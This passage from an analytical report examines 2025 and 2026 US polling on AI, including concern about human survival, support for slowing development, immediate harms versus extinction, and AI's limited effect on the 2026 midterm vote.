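Only 31% of adults in that survey said that AI does more harm than good, while 85% were concerned about its use in hiring. At least 54% (85 − 31) were therefore concerned about AI in hiring but did not give the "more harm" answer. This suggests that worry about a particular use of AI is common among people with a balanced view of the technology.

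### Polls about particular risks

Several pollsters asked about more specific dangers in September and October 2026, four or five months after that year's Bentley-Gallup survey. AI's dangers were in the news at the time, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) notes that even the leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

In a national poll released on September 30, Quinnipiac University asked adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which add up to the 73% in its headline. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

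An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, published on October 21, asked about several possible consequences of the growth of AI. ABC News reports these shares of adults seeing a "high risk" of each:

| Possible consequence | "High risk" |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
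| Increasing economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Extinction ranks last among the risks, but a third of adults is still a large share for a danger that serious. About as many (34%) saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier.

The two polls' figures on human survival, 73% from Quinnipiac and 33% from Ipsos, are probably compatible, because a person can be somewhat concerned about a risk they consider low. The share of Quinnipiac respondents who were "very concerned", 38%, is much closer to the Ipsos figure.

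### Slow down, but don't stop

Large majorities want more caution with AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in the AP-NORC poll of September 24 to 28, 64% said AI technology in the US was developing too fast, while only 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers.

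Respondents could call all of those priorities important without giving anything up. Quinnipiac's question on safety standards included a trade-off, and support was just as high. In its poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. According to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), 81% in the same poll considered safety more important than staying at the forefront of innovation, and 14% put innovation first.

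Support for a complete stop is harder to measure. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) concluded from its September poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 adults and found that just under two-thirds favored an immediate pause until developers prove safety. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many people must have supported both. Quinnipiac made people choose one, which probably explains much of the difference between its 30% and the institute's two-thirds. When a poll offers only a pause, its supporters tend to include people who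 would be satisfied with a slowdown.

### Why 73% can fear for human survival when 39% call AI harmful

If the two polls describe the same population, at least 34% of adults (73 − 39) are concerned about human survival but did not say that AI does more harm than good. Only 9% said it does more good than harm, so at least 25% (34 − 9) are concerned about survival and chose the middle answer.

These results are consistent because Quinnipiac asked about what future systems could do, while Bentley and Gallup ask what AI does. People can worry about future systems without thinking that AI does more harm than good.

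The overlap could also be much smaller than it seems. About 27% of adults didn't tell Quinnipiac they were concerned about humanity's survival. All of them could have told Gallup that AI does more harm than good because of jobs, advertisements or electricity bills. That would leave only 12 of the 39 percentage points for people concerned about survival. The true number is probably much higher, but the totals alone can't rule out one that low.

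The calculation assumes that opinion stayed the same between May and September, despite the warnings in the news. The Ipsos poll avoids this problem because the same people answered both questions. Of those adults, 57% called AI bad for society and 33% saw a high risk of extinction. At least 24% therefore considered AI bad for society without seeing a high risk of extinction, which is more than four in ten of those with a negative view.

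### Is the harm answer evidence that people fear catastrophe?

Some people worried about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe) concluded from Monmouth's January 2023 poll that the American public already shared their concern. They had good evidence, since 55% of adults polled were very or somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. They also pointed to the 41% who expected AI to do more harm than good.

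The 55% who were worried about human existence support the conclusion about extinction, although some were only somewhat worried, and earlier questions in a long interview may have raised the figure. The 41% who expected more harm than good add very little support. Between Monmouth's 2015 and 2023 polls, the share worried about human existence rose from 44% to 55%, while the share expecting more harm than good hardly changed. If the harm answer mainly reflected fear of extinction, it should have risen too.

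More recent figures suggest the same. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that this concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but hardly changed among conservatives (from 45% to 44%). The share of Bentley-Gallup respondents who said AI does more harm than good was almost the same in 2026 as in 2023. This comparison is weaker than Monmouth's because the polls come from different companies and YouGov's latest figures are from September, after the new warnings.

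Questions about catastrophe are better evidence that the public fears catastrophe, and they drew high numbers even in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70% of voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. However, it is easy to agree that something should be a priority, and agreeing doesn't mean that a person expects extinction.

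News coverage often reports such answers as stronger feelings. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, September 2026) covered a Politico poll about whether AI could destroy humanity. Two days earlier, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) had combined a poll result with a senator's call to "pump the brakes" until there are rules. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which probably covered the same poll, more cautiously reported that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. People who call a risk moderate may be afraid, but the headline writer chose the word "terrified".

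### Was the easing in 2024 and 2025 a sign of acceptance?

The opposite reading, that Americans were getting used to AI until 2026, is reasonable. The share who said AI does more harm than good fell, trust in businesses' use of AI rose, and more people were using the technology. One would expect these changes if people had feared AI mainly because it was new.

But fewer people calling AI harmful did not mean that people wanted more of it or wanted it sooner. In May 2025, when the harm answer was at its lowest, Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that 77% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% preferred speed, even if it led to mistakes. As the harm answer declined, the middle answer had also grown more than the good one.

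People's use of AI also kept growing as their views of it became more negative in 2026. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of adults who had used AI to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026. The share who had used it to analyze data rose from 17% to 27%.

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that even among people who used AI every day in August 2026, 48% were worried about it.

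### Do people worry more about immediate harms than about extinction?

People generally consider immediate harms from AI more likely than extinction. The most detailed evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants saw news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others saw headlines about present-day harms or benefits, and a control group saw no headlines.

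In the last experiment, 4,800 Americans rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large an impact each would have. They rated existential risks as clearly less likely than immediate ones such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about the same, though one would expect the end of humanity to score higher. Participants may have rated everything serious near the top of a ten-point scale, or they may have pictured extinction only vaguely.

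The experiments also tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present-day problems. Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. One experiment found weak evidence that the headlines made those harms seem less serious, but the next did not reproduce it. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses this study to argue that worries about AI tend to reinforce each other. The data support the weaker claim that one worry doesn't reduce the other.

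Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people sign up for studies, so the ratings are not estimates for the whole population. But polls of the general public, including the Ipsos results above, show a similar pattern. Quinnipiac also found that 52% of adults were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. This is a slightly different distinction, because a person using AI could also cause a catastrophe.

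Warning people about extinction also seems to be a poor way to get them involved in politics. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The test predates the warnings of autumn 2026, so the gap may have narrowed.

### Do worries about AI change how people vote?

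The November 2026 midterm elections suggest that AI mattered to many voters but decided few votes for candidates. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which leaves about three in ten for all other issues combined, including AI. The poll included about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News, so chance had little effect on these figures.

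Data centers were the most visible AI issue of the 2026 campaign. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls showing that they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. Most people who opposed having one in their community voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed them, but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Opposition has more effect when people can vote on data centers directly. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report* page lists an Epoch Times article that cites the 2026 survey, with a headline saying that data centers were losing 38 to 1 at the ballot box. Even those votes are weak evidence of fear of AI itself, since a data center also affects its neighbors' water, electricity bills and views.

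Voters who are worried about AI also have no obvious party to choose. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. This could change if the parties' supporters move further apart on AI. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.
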